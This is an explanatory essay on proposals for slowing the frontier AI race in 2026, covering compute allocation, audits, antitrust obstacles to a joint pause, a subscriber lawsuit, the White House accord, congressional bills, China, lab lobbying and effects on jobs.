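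Labs might also reduce the danger without slowing capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how much extra computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. A lab that moved computing power away from customers on its own would also give them a reason to leave, so even this measure would probably require a rule for all labs.

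Whichever design they chose, the labs would need a way to catch cheating. A company could obey a waiting period on the chips it reported and break it on others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and have independent auditors check the reports. The labs could start this now, and it would be a good test of their intentions because it costs little and slows nobody down.

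Auditors would still have trouble distinguishing safety research from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving perhaps 25% of computing power for research whose code and results the company must publish, with few exceptions. A company would probably not use that share for its best commercial ideas.

### Can competitors legally agree to pause?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

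Felstead doubts that safety would be a reliable antitrust defense. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from them. But a lab would still risk years of lawsuits and damages of three times the loss.

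The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how it is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but little stops a company from carrying on. If the companies sign a pact, the risk is high. If they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

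On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the leaders' public support for his essay amounted to an illegal deal that would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cited the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They object only to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down by itself.

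The lawsuit looks weak. The leaders praised an idea without agreeing on a limit or a date, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models in November. But the suit may still make the labs' lawyers more cautious about anything specific.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. Both positions are reasonable. Labs can improve their own security and admit evaluators without any agreement, but a binding pause is much riskier. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose other ways to organize safety talks.

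The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into guidance for competitors who work together. Guidance could make labs less afraid to discuss safety with each other, but it would not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

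Informal government approval would not protect the labs either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, even though the companies argued that federal officials had known about it and gone along. A law that required every developer to slow down would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private pact, but not to lobbying together for a law. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that competitors may campaign together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. The subscribers who sued say they don't object to this. So a lab can't use antitrust law as an excuse for not lobbying for a slowdown that binds everyone.

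### What has Washington done?

President Trump has rejected the calls to slow down. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. Barack Obama wants the public to have a say, and Kamala Harris has called for federal oversight and international agreements.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

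None of these controls would require a company to slow down, though the evaluators could help enforce a later agreement. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

Some members of Congress want much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals that lawmakers had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on the question of speed:

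- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not keep the company from using the model to build the next one.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

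Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the tasks would become about 32 times as long over those 18 months. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a strong law, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

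### Would China agree?

American companies could slow down for a while even if China did not. Parrack thinks the United States would lose little by doing so because it has a huge advantage in computing power. He considers whether Chinese companies might pool their chips while American ones could not, and whether export controls on chips might fail.

The AI Futures Project thinks a short slowdown would not be enough. Lifland expects it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, an agreement with China is probably necessary. Larsen and Dean make a similar point about their own proposal. They estimate it would gain a year, which they would use to put something more lasting in place. Amodei seems more optimistic about what the United States can achieve alone, though his plan also includes coordination with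 China.

China's first public response was hostile. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. But Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and Guo could have been objecting to that warning rather than to a slower pace. His remarks do not show that China would refuse a fair offer, and China says it favors international cooperation on AI.

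The two governments have taken one small step. The White House announced around a Chinese state visit in September that it was moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei's November essay praises. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

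Anthropic's position makes a deal with China harder to imagine. In a paper about the state of AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement. China has little reason to sign a deal that would keep it permanently behind. Supporters of the controls could reply that they give the United States something to bargain with, but this is true only if the United States is willing to relax them in return for verified limits.

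### Do the labs lobby for what they say they want?

Anthropic has asked for more regulation than its American rivals have. In June Amodei called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement as well. Anthropic also donated $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

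But the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in the fall was much weaker than Amodei's public warnings. Anthropic has promised to revise it. If the new version includes the speed limit from his November essay, and Anthropic campaigns for it as hard as it does for its commercial interests, the company's claim to want a joint slowdown will be much more believable.

OpenAI's record is less consistent with what its leaders say. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter cited in AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. In June 2026 it published a plan for federal regulation. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan's "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. The main state laws already in place require safety plans, incident reports and in one case audits, but do not limit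 how fast a company may improve its models.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and opposed politicians who wanted strict state AI laws. He gave his own money, and by November he and Altman were proposing limits on AI's abilities. He may have changed his mind, but that would be easier to believe if he now paid for a campaign for such limits.

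Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed pacing in September but did not commit Google or xAI to any particular law. A lab that blames the race on its rivals could at least name a bill it supports and publish the conditions under which it would stop.

### Who would benefit from a slower race?

Some critics suspect that the leading labs want to slow down in order to stay ahead. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Amodei's talk of the frontier "functions like a moat". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the rules he wants would conveniently crush his competitors.

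Whether a joint slowdown would protect the leading labs from competition depends on its design. Suppose one lab has ten times as many chips as another. If both may use 15% of them for capabilities research, the larger lab keeps its tenfold advantage. Expensive tests and monitoring also favor large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. But a waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any before would hold back the leader while others caught up. Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model in November, so such a rule would hardly protect it from competitors.

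Governments could reduce the problem by exempting small developers until their models reached a dangerous level, but any rule strict enough to slow the race will still make it harder for new developers to enter. If the danger is real, that burden is justified, but the leading companies should not decide who bears it.

Karpf objects less to a slower pace than to letting companies choose it. He believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his business, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock sale. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI labs to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a lab may start hoping for a job there at several times their current pay. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm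 Arthur Andersen and its client Enron.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposals, which would give evaluators legal backing, though Karpf would still not want Anthropic to write the law. The labs know the most about their own systems, so lawmakers need their evidence, but lawmakers can use it without letting the labs decide how much risk the public should accept.

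### Would slowing down protect jobs?

A joint slowdown would give some workers more time. Lifland expects that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of three and a half to five months. In the earlier example of 10 million office workers, that delay would be worth $180 billion to $260 billion in wages, on the same assumptions.

A cap on research could speed up layoffs among people whose work today's models can nearly do. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of computing power rises from 19% to 51%. AI would probably become cheaper and easier to get, so an employer who had been waiting for prices to fall might lay people off sooner. The cap would still protect people whose work only a better model could do. Gan's proposal to take computing power from customers would instead protect people whose jobs are already at risk, but it wouldn't delay better models.

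None of these designs would compensate anyone for a lost job. Congress could tie the pace of AI development to job losses, for instance by telling the agency in charge of the waiting period to lengthen it when unemployment rises. Amodei's five principles for a law do not include this. Anthropic proposes wage insurance and a larger safety net separately, so Congress could adopt his whole plan for slowing AI and give workers only a few more months of pay.
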